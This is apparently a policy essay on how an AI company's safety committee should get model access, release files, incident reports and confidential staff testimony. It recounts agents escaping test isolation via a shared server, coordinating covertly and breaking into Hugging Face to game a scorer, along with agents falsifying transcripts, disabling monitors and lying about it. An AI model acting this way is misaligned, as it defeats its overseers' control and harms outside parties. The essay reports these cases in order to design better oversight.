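The best argument for giving the committee a copy of the weights is that its testers could work independently, running any experiment at any time without management knowing what they were looking for. They wouldn't have to wonder whether the company had given them a better-behaved checkpoint, and they would still have the model if the company deleted it after an incident. The US board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites spent about two years getting restrictions on its access lifted. A committee with its own copy of a model could keep testing while it contested similar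 restrictions.

Having its own copy of the model would give the committee less independence than it might seem. Running a frontier model takes expensive hardware and engineers who know how to use it, and a part-time committee has neither. The copy would also soon be out of date, because developers keep training and adjusting their models. The committee would need a new copy for every important checkpoint, and management could delay any of them.

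A right to have trusted people test the weights where they are would provide most of the benefit. METR assessed four companies' most capable internal models, and its account of what they provided doesn't mention copies of weights. OpenAI's nonprofit already has a contractual right to AI models it reasonably requires, which could support such tests. A charter should give the committee's testers the right to:

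- run their own tests on any checkpoint, including tests that involve its internals or further training;
- keep the content of some tests from the developer until they have finished;
- verify which checkpoint they are testing;
- have the developer preserve that checkpoint for a fixed period, so that they can repeat a test.

Testers can use a cryptographic hash to check that the released model has the same weights they tested. A hash is a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The testers compute the hash of the weights they test, and the committee keeps it. On release day, someone they trust computes the hash of the weights going to users and checks that the two match. A thief couldn't reconstruct the weights from the hash. The company could still run the same weights with different instructions or safeguards, so the testers need to record those as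 well.

This arrangement still relies on the developer's computers, and a determined company could probably cheat. But a committee that suspects its management of swapping models needs a regulator or a court more than a copy of the weights. For almost any committee, holding the weights would add too little to justify the risk of theft.

### The theft and leak objection

A developer has good reason to worry about that risk. A company can cut off a user who misuses its service, but it can't recall stolen weights. The thief can run the model without monitoring and train away its safeguards. If the model can help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, the theft could cause the kind of disaster the committee exists to prevent. Intelligence services and criminals would look for the easiest copy to steal, and the committee's would probably be less secure than the company's.

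Lower levels of access carry risks too. Competitors could use raw chains of thought to train their own models. An attacker might learn from a detailed biological evaluation which steps are hard and how to get past them, and a list of a safeguard's failures is close to a set of instructions for bypassing it. Committee members also have other jobs, sometimes alongside people who work with rival developers. One leak would give management a strong case for reducing all members' access, so members who care about oversight should take these risks as seriously as management does.

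Many leaks would be accidental. In its account of its security measures, METR warns staff about thin walls, calendar entries displayed outside meeting rooms, and bets on public prediction markets about subjects they have inside knowledge of. Even telling someone that METR doesn't have access to a model can reveal information, because people may work out by elimination which models it does have access to.

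The usual safeguards against leaks are supervised rooms, company devices and lists of named readers. In a supervised room, members and testers read the most sensitive records on machines with no internet connection and leave their phones outside. For less sensitive material, the company can lend them locked laptops, log which files they open and disable the laptops remotely. A list of named readers limits how many people can leak a document and makes leaks easier to trace.

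METR's own practice comes close to the last two. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or see its outputs, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. They can log in to most services only from preapproved devices, and software checks the logs for unusual access. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations. This is METR's description of itself, so we can't tell from it how well the measures work. METR also mentions a log of slips and near misses, which suggests that even a careful organisation expects some.

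These precautions can also let management monitor the committee. If executives can see which transcripts a member opened on a company laptop, they can tell what the member is worried about and prepare an answer, or find out which employee raised the issue. The company's security team should therefore keep the access logs and disclose them to executives only when it has evidence of a leak.

Security concerns justify limiting which committee members read a document and where they read it, but not withholding it from the whole committee. A charter can include this rule and bar a release until management finds a safe way to show the committee what it requested.

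### A minimum file for a release decision

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, divide the oversight of AI systems into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A file for a release decision should have something on each, since staff may already be using the model. At a minimum it should contain:

1. The checkpoint the company wants to release, the checkpoints it tested, and every change between them.
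2. The safety case, with its main assumptions and any written disagreement from staff.
3. A list of all the evaluations staff planned, including the ones they skipped and why.
4. Full results and test methods, including failed and discarded runs.
5. Searchable transcripts with raw chains of thought.
6. How often the model suspected a test, and what is known about the effect on its behaviour.
7. Whether any training rewarded or penalised the chain of thought.
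8. Reports from outside testers as they first wrote them, with a note of what access they had.
9. Results from tests of the safeguards and monitoring, including what the monitors missed, and how the company protects the weights.
10. A history of the model's internal use, including when it began, what systems the model could reach, and any incidents.

The committee's staff should choose which transcripts to read, and choose some of them at random. If a problem affects 1 percent of runs, a random sample of 300 transcripts has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one example. The committee can't assume this of transcripts that management selects, however many there are. One analyst might read 300 transcripts in a week or two if they are short.

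Companies should prepare a separate file on internal deployment before staff start using a model. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, before internal use. They also recommend that companies write a system card at that stage, describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, and share it with selected staff and government agencies. A safety committee should also receive it.

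Much of this material may already exist. The contents of Anthropic's August 2026 report include a review process before internal deployment, notes on unreleased models, and a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use. They also refer to one model only as "Model 2". The company may have good reasons to use such a label in a public report, but the committee should have a register of every frontier model the company is training or using that gives both real names and codenames.

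Developers produce too many checkpoints for a committee to examine a full file on each. A sensible rule would require a new internal-deployment file when a model is clearly more capable than the last one the committee reviewed, or when the company gives an existing model significant new permissions. Permissions matter because the same checkpoint might be allowed only to answer staff questions in March, but to write code, start training runs and change the software that monitors it by June.

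## Getting incident reports to the committee in time

The company sends the committee a release file when it is ready to, but incidents can happen at any time, often while the people involved are busy, so the committee needs a separate rule for them. The rule must specify what counts as an incident or a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but didn't), who decides that, and how soon the committee must be told. It must also specify whether the committee gets a written account or the underlying logs, and who may close the case.

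### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation and looking for ways to cheat on it. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access, but they shared a server that supplied them with software packages. They learned to use the server to message each other and reach the internet.

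The dates in this table come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first note for other agents on the server | Apparently nobody |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
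| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious network activity | Responders trace it to an evaluation and the message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4 | Heavy use by the agents crashes the server | Responders open a security incident on July 5 and find that someone has taken administrator-level control |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume on a rebuilt server | |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | Apparently nobody |
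| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and link its agents to the break-in | OpenAI's security team |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Other accounts mostly agree, though Fortune (2026) put the agents' entry into Hugging Face's servers on July 9. OpenAI says they collected Hugging Face users' credentials on July 10 and broke in on July 11. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with the nonprofit Redwood Research, also dates the start of the attack to July 11.

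METR could not do the same for the earlier dates. OpenAI set the scope of METR's review as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed were from July 7 or later. The review also did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed in May and June, the period that matters most for a reporting rule.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board, although one team had seen activity on it in late May. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the break-in.

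The public does not know what anyone told the Safety and Security Committee before July 21, or when. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its statement of that date that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new controls, so the members knew something by then. The August report describes the committee's oversight role in general terms but does not say when the committee was first notified. The maker of the server software, by contrast, heard about one of the vulnerabilities on July 6.

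### Three rules applied to the incident

Suppose the committee's charter had contained one of these rules.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Committee hears by | Relative to the break-in on July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The company concludes that its model probably harmed an outsider (July 20) | 72 hours | July 23 | 12 days after |
| Formal incident | Staff open a security incident involving a model (July 5) | 24 hours | July 6 | 5 days before |
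| Behaviour | Anyone at the company sees a model use access or a communication channel that nobody gave it (about May 26) | 24 hours | About May 27 | About 45 days before |

The harm rule would produce the fewest reports, and management would probably prefer it. In this case, it would have let management tell the committee two days after telling the public.

Under the formal-incident rule, members would have heard a day before the evaluations resumed, early enough to ask whether restarting was wise. But they would probably have read about a compromised server and not the message board, since the leaders in charge didn't know about the board. Staff also opened the incident only because the agents had overloaded the server, and a less active group of agents might have gone on for weeks without causing a crash.

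The behaviour rule gives by far the earliest warning, though it depends on an employee recognising what they have seen. Even if the team in May had dismissed what it saw, the alert on June 27 would have led to a notice by June 28, 13 days before the break-in. The people who responded to the alert understood that day that agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network. They judged that the evaluation could continue. Under the behaviour rule they could still have made that decision, but they would have had to notify the committee.

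An early notice might not have changed anything. Part-time members could have been as unworried as the responders, and their clearest power is over releases, so they might only have been able to ask questions about an internal test. But they would have had all the warnings in one place, whereas at OpenAI, as at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, different people held different pieces of evidence. A committee that had the reports from late May, June 27 and July 5 together would have been more likely to ask why agents kept getting out.

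### Testing the rules on other cases

On June 18, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The company told the responsible agency 84 days later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that this was too slow.

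OpenAI and Albanese disagree about what the model did. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the model accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server. Neither has found evidence that the model reached patient records.

A harm rule would have let management argue that there was nothing to report. The behaviour rule fits better, but management could still have argued that the model had permission, because the portal also offers public data to anonymous users. The rule should therefore require a report whenever a model *appears* to have gone beyond its permission, and the company can dispute that afterwards.

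A reporting rule can help only after somebody discovers the incident. The notice to the committee should then list any outsiders affected and whether the company has told them. Management would be uncomfortable sending the committee a monthly list that still marked an affected outsider, such as an Australian government agency, as "not told".

OpenAI has also acknowledged that it never publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company then wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. That promise was about telling the public, so a committee shouldn't assume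 it will cover reports to its members.

The behaviour rule works less well for two cases that OpenAI described on October 20. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on October 3 an agent switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Its instructions barred it from sending messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not done so.

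Neither agent is known to have harmed an outsider, so the harm rule would not have covered either incident. OpenAI did not consider the incidents its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), so a rule limited to the top severity level would not have covered them either. The behaviour rule as worded might also have failed, because the agents may have used only permissions they already had. It needs to mention monitoring explicitly. With that change, if staff noticed each event the same day, the committee would have heard by October 4 and October 7, about two weeks before the public.

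OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring. A rule that covered only "misaligned" or "deliberate" behaviour would have left both cases waiting for an answer that the company didn't have. The triggers should describe what the model did and leave out why. A notice could be due whenever anyone working for the company has reason to believe that a model:

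1. used, or tried to use, a system, account or network without apparent permission;
2. exchanged information with other agents through a channel that nobody set up for the purpose;
3. switched off, weakened or avoided monitoring, or altered a record of its own actions;
4. gave staff a false account of any of these.

Cybersecurity evaluations need an exception because they test a model by having it attack something. The evaluation plan should list the permitted targets, and the exception should cover only those.

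### Who decides, and how fast

The people running a test are badly placed to decide whether the committee hears about a problem with it, because they want the results, may have caused the problem, and have probably seen many strange events that turned out to be harmless. They should be able to say in the report that they think an event was minor, but not to withhold the report.

Some events can be reported automatically. Since the incident, OpenAI has connected its monitors of models' reasoning to a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively rule out an alert as false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

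OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, such as unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. These overlap heavily with the triggers above, so a committee could get much of what it needs by having the company also send escalations to the committee's staff.

A reporting deadline should run from when any employee first notices the event. If it runs from when the company "confirms" or "determines" something, a slow investigation also delays the report. In the Hugging Face case, responders noticed the agents' activity on June 27, but OpenAI did not connect it with harm to an outsider until July 20.

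Twenty-four hours is enough time for staff to send a brief notice identifying the model, what it did, whether it is still running, who outside the company is affected, and which logs they have saved. A fuller account could follow within seven days of the event's discovery. For the June 27 alert, that account would have been due on July 4, the day the server crashed. The chair also needs the power to call a meeting at short notice, since the next regular one may be ten weeks away.

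### Narrative or raw logs

The committee should get a narrative of the incident first, because hardly anyone could read the logs in time. METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

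But an account written during an incident can be wrong about important points. On July 21, OpenAI wrote that the models had targeted test solutions in Hugging Face's production database. After reviewing the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A mistake was understandable, since OpenAI had linked its agents to the break-in only a day before its statement. Still, the agents' aim affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents trying to fool the scorer.

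The committee's staff or advisers therefore need access to the logs starting on the day of the first notice, even if they open only a few. They also need to be able to ask for more. METR pointed out gaps in the data it had received, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and eventually gave them a more complete set.

Transcripts can be unreliable too. Agents in this incident researched how to alter records of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. For serious cases, staff should compare the transcripts with records that the agents could not reach, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

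The company should save a copy of everything before it starts repairs. Rebuilding the crashed server in July wiped OpenAI's message board, but responders had already preserved the old server's storage.

### Who may close the case

Management should be free to stop a test or shut down a model without asking anyone, but it should have to ask before restarting. After blocking the route the agents had used to gain administrator access, OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7. The agents were back on the internet on July 8. Someone reviewing the repairs on July 6 could reasonably have thought the problem was fixed. To learn that it wasn't, they would have had to ask whether the agents had escaped in other ways before.

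For events that meet one of the four triggers, the charter could require management to notify the committee before a restart and get its agreement before closing the case. Before the committee agreed, management would have to explain the cause and report on a search for earlier examples. The Decoder describes METR's call for independent investigations of this kind, in which investigators could search training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred. Such a search would have been useful here because the message board began in training, two months before the break-in.

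If management can't explain the cause, the case should stay open. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the two October cases when it published them, so under this rule both would have stayed open. An open case need not stop all related work, but the committee should review it at every meeting until someone can explain it or the company retires the model.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

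The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which roughly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

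The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale, so only the last definition could plausibly cover it. The agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts look like deception, but lawyers could argue at length about whether the attempts showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The same question applies to the agent that removed its monitor in October and denied doing so. Even if the events of June 27 had qualified, the 15 days would have run until July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

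None of the Act's incident clauses requires a developer to tell its board or a safety committee about an incident. Large developers must also submit regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Act separately provides for quarterly reports to directors on anonymous employee complaints.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Act and with European rules, follows the same pattern. Staff notify "appropriate internal teams" of an incident and report it to the authorities where the law requires. The committee is entitled to hear about material changes to the framework, such as a new incident procedure, but the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to telling it about incidents. OpenAI's internal response plan may do so.

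A drafter can close part of this gap with one sentence requiring the company to send the committee any incident report it makes to a government, no later than the government receives it. The committee would still need its own reporting triggers for anything the law doesn't cover.

### Would the committee drown in minor reports?

Agents do odd things constantly, so a broad rule could result in the committee getting hundreds of trivial notices. Members would then stop reading them, and the committee might be worse off than under a narrow rule. This is a serious risk for a committee like OpenAI's, which has no visible staff of its own.

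Grouping related events into one report can greatly reduce the number of notices the committee receives. About 1,200 agents used the July message board, but the committee would have needed only one notice, with updates. The company can also keep minor events in a log that the committee's staff can search, and send members only a monthly count by type. A sudden rise in the count may deserve more attention than any single event in it.

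A committee could use OpenAI's 30-minute test to filter automated alerts, receiving only those that the teams can't dismiss in that time. Such alerts are supposed to stop the teams' work, so the company already has a strong reason to keep them rare. If there were too many for a committee to read, the stoppages would also keep the company from running its experiments.

The filter tempts teams to dismiss alerts too quickly. To check for this, the committee's staff could read a random sample of dismissed alerts, as they would with transcripts. A sample of 60 would probably reveal the problem if the teams had wrongly dismissed 5 percent of alerts.

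### Does sharing reports give up legal privilege?

Legal privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. After an incident, the lawyers often hire the technical investigators, hoping that privilege will cover the findings too. OpenAI, for example, describes the security firm CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". If management passes such findings to someone outside the privilege, the company may lose that protection, and people suing it may be able to read them. Company lawyers therefore have a legitimate reason to tell management to send the committee as little as possible.

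However, most of what the committee needs is not privileged. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. Server logs, transcripts and an engineer's note from the day of the event would exist even if no lawyer had been involved. OpenAI published a 38-page account about five weeks after it disclosed the incident, even though outside lawyers were involved in the response, so privilege can't have been a good reason to keep the same facts from the committee.

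Hiring investigators through lawyers doesn't always protect their reports from disclosure in a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been much different without the prospect of a lawsuit.

The lawyers' own advice is harder to share, and the risk of losing legal privilege depends on the committee's relationship to the company. A company's directors can normally read advice to the company without endangering privilege. A committee of a parent nonprofit belongs to a separate legal entity, and an outside panel is even further removed. Either can sign an agreement with the company in advance to share advice on matters where their legal interests match. But courts don't always accept these agreements, and those interests may diverge if the committee suspects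 management of hiding something.

The safest arrangement is to keep two documents. Engineers write a factual report for the committee as part of their ordinary work, and the lawyers write a separate memo on who might sue and what to do about it. The factual report could still end up in court and cost the company money, a risk that comes with having an overseer. The committee usually doesn't need the memo. The committee's charter should bar management from delaying or withholding the factual report because lawyers are involved.

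## Letting the committee talk to staff without management present

An incident report contains only what its writers noticed and were willing to write down. To learn the rest, a committee has to talk to the people who do the work, with their managers not present. It needs three channels for this.

| | Scheduled sessions | Requested interviews | Confidential reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | The leads of the main safety teams | Anyone the committee picks | Any employee or contractor |
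| Who arranges it | The committee's secretary, a year ahead | The committee's staff, who contact the person directly | The person reporting |
| Who learns of it | Everyone knows the dates, but only those present know what the leads said | Management knows that interviews are happening, but not with whom | One or two people who receive reports for the committee |
| What protects the speaker | Attendance is routine, so it reveals nothing | The committee interviews several people at once | Anonymity and a ban on retaliation |
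| What it catches best | Skipped tests, shortages and disagreements about results | The details of a particular event or decision | Problems that managers don't know about or are causing |

### Scheduled sessions with safety leads

The committee should meet the leads at least every quarter and before each major release. It will learn more from narrow questions than from asking whether they have any concerns. For example, it could ask which test they wanted to run but couldn't, or what they would change in the report management sent the committee.

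A charter should identify the leads by subject, because companies reorganise their teams. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denied this but agreed that each subject, such as cybersecurity or biological risk, has its own research lead. These leads all report to the head of safety. A committee entitled to meet "the head of Preparedness" might have been left with nobody to meet. The committee should meet each lead separately, without the head of safety, so that it doesn't have to rely on one executive's summary of several subjects.

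The leads are managers too and may have softened a finding themselves. Adding one or two engineers from each team, in rotation, would partly correct for this.

### Interviews the committee requests

Interviews are most useful when the committee already knows about an incident. In the Hugging Face case, the leaders handling the server crash did not know that another team had seen the agents' message board. A committee notified of the crash could have asked to interview the engineers who ran the evaluations, and one of them might have mentioned the board.

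The committee's staff should contact employees directly. If requests went through a liaison, as the US Energy Department's 2018 order on its safety board required, management would know whom the committee wanted to talk to and could prepare them first. The company's lawyers should also stay out of these meetings, since they represent the company, but employees should be free to bring their own lawyer or a colleague.

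If the committee follows up a tip by interviewing only the person who sent it, management can easily guess the source. If the committee instead interviews ten people from the same group, some of them chosen at random, a manager with no other information has a one in ten chance of guessing correctly. The manager's chance may be higher in practice, for example if only three of the ten knew about the test described in the tip.

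### Confidential reports from any employee

Audit committees of listed US companies must already have a channel for accounting complaints. A similar channel for a safety committee should lead to the committee's own staff or to an outside law firm it hires. Human resources and the company's general counsel both work for management, so neither should receive the reports first.

Whoever receives a report should rewrite it before passing anything to management, because colleagues may recognise the author's phrasing. A vague report is almost useless if the recipient can't ask an anonymous reporter further questions, so they also need a way to do this, such as a secure mailbox that the reporter can open from a personal device.

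### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's review of it. Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On October 9 it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It gave no details of what they had done. The company did not link the dismissals to METR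 or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The researchers gave three different accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can still see what a model is doing and why. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

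On October 8, Korbak and colleagues published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They deny leaking information for an article in The Information about whether people could monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They write that Balesni kept managers informed, coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say the company never raised with them.

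Their account of Wang's case is the most specific. OpenAI had given Wang access to the executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when Wang no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's messages kept arriving in the same inbox as Wang's own. Wang opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. If this account is right, it also gives a good reason to keep confidential reports off company email, where an assistant or a recruiter may have access to the recipient's messages.

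Both sides' accounts of Korbak's dismissal could be accurate. An employee can break an information rule while talking to an evaluator, and the company can dismiss them for the breach without objecting to the conversation. The main question is whether there was a clear rule at the time. OpenAI referred to "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Korbak and colleagues write that nobody had run such an investigation before and that the company was still developing its policies as the work went on. The committee, unlike outsiders, could probably settle much of this by reading the policies, checking when they took effect and comparing them with what Korbak sent METR.

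Korbak and colleagues also write that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They offer no survey or examples, and people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral. But their reasoning is plausible whoever is right about the firings. An engineer who doesn't know why the three were fired can't tell whether their own calls with METR put their job at risk, and the cautious choice is to stop making them.

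The committee had apparently not replied publicly by October 11, though it may have replied privately, and three days is a short time to look into three personnel cases. The letter also asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators, because the three feared the company would use their firings to end or restrict such work.

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* that the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. According to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner's alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers after redacting the confidential parts.

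Aschenbrenner said in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had formally warned him for sending board members a memo about weak security, and had later cited the memo as a major reason for firing him. The company denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Even a committee entitled to receive such a memo may never get one if employees believe they could be fired for sending it.

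### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after news of the October dismissals, reports appeared that David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, had resigned from its safety team. Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that former colleagues were smart and hard-working but that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson urged AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

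Robinson mainly criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch, which covered the essay, did not report any connection with the dismissals.

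OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin also reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that same week because it had failed its safety tests. So warnings inside the company did sometimes have an effect.

The public doesn't know whether Robinson had ever told the committee any of this. Robinson, who was in charge of OpenAI's launch safety reports and had worked there for three and a half years, would have been an obvious choice for a private session. A charter should also require the committee to offer an exit interview to everyone who leaves a safety role. People who are leaving have less to fear from their managers, though they may still hold company stock or want a reference. Exit agreements must not stop them from speaking to the committee. In May 2024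 OpenAI released most former employees from promises not to criticise it, after reports that people who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned.

### When staff may share confidential information

The rules should differ for the committee and for its evaluators.

Employees should be free to tell committee members and the committee's own staff anything about the company's models and safety practices without asking permission. Members already owe the company confidentiality, so telling them something is not a leak. A few details, such as a working method for making a pathogen, are too dangerous to send to anyone. The employee can instead tell the committee that the material exists, and members can read it in a supervised room.

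Evaluators are outsiders who may also work for competitors, so some limits on what employees tell them are reasonable. Before the work starts, the committee should approve a written scope that lists the models, systems and incidents it covers, and anything off limits. Employees assigned to the work could then share anything within that scope. A named member of the committee's staff should decide doubtful cases within one working day, and management could appeal to the chair. If managers made these decisions, employees would need permission from the people under review to describe what those people had done.

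Neither rule would have covered Balesni's talks with other companies, which were not part of an evaluation. Management can reasonably set limits on such work, as long as it does so in writing and in advance.

Management should be able to suspend an employee's access at once, because the company can't wait for a committee meeting if someone is copying model weights to a private laptop. But whenever it suspends or dismisses someone in a safety role, it should send the committee's chair the policy the person is accused of breaking, the evidence and the person's written reply within 24 hours. This duty has to cover everyone in a safety role because management shouldn't know who has spoken to the committee. The committee could then object while people still remember what happened. It wouldn't need a veto over dismissals, which would turn it into an employment tribunal.

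### California's whistleblower clauses

SB 53, the California law that requires developers to report critical safety incidents, also added whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code. These protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. That definition clearly includes someone who runs dangerous-capability evaluations, but it may not include an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming. It also doesn't mention contractors.

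A frontier developer may not use a policy or contract to stop a covered employee from disclosing certain information, or retaliate against one who does. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The protection applies to disclosures to:

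- the state's attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal process for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and what they have done in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, excluding anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report.

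The Act makes retaliation easier to prove than in an ordinary lawsuit. A dismissed employee, for example, has to show only that a protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins.

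A safety committee is not on the list of recipients. A company director might count as a person with authority over the employee, but a member of an outside panel or a nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board probably wouldn't. An evaluator such as METR is not on the list either, so the Act would not obviously have protected Korbak's communications with it.

Access to the quarterly reports has a similar gap. At OpenAI, the committee's chair should receive them along with the directors' other papers, but Paul Christiano has no published right to them. The company's officers receive the reports, except any that accuse them. The executive who approved a research programme may therefore read an employee's complaint about it.

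A charter can fill these gaps by treating a report to the committee or its evaluators like a report to the attorney general, covering contractors and every employee, and dropping the requirement that the danger be catastrophic, which few early warnings would meet. For example, a note that agents were leaving each other messages on a server probably wouldn't have met it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates frontier developers but has no comparable whistleblower clauses. The state's general labour law protects workers, including many contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect current and former workers who report AI security weaknesses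 or violations to regulators, Congress or someone in the company with authority to investigate. None of these laws gives a committee the right to call an employee in for an interview.

### Does direct contact undermine managers?

If a manager overrules an engineer about a test and the engineer takes the argument to the committee, the manager may resent it, and the committee will hear only the engineer's side. If this happens often, managers may avoid hard decisions or stop discussing them openly. Staff may also use the channel to promote a cause. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development, and some of them might see any new model as a reason to complain. Other employees may think the safety team is too cautious and tell the committee so.

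The committee can limit the damage by collecting information from staff without giving them instructions. It should check claims against transcripts and logs, and hear the manager's side before drawing a conclusion. An engineer who objects to the company's whole strategy may still be right that someone skipped a test, and the committee can check this in the test records. Complaints about pay or personal conflicts can go to human resources if the person who raised them agrees.

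These measures don't fully answer the objection. A manager can't respond properly to an accusation without knowing its details, and the details may reveal who made it. The committee will sometimes have to choose between acting on a report and protecting its source. It should tell staff who make reports this at the start and let them withdraw.

### Signs that a channel has failed

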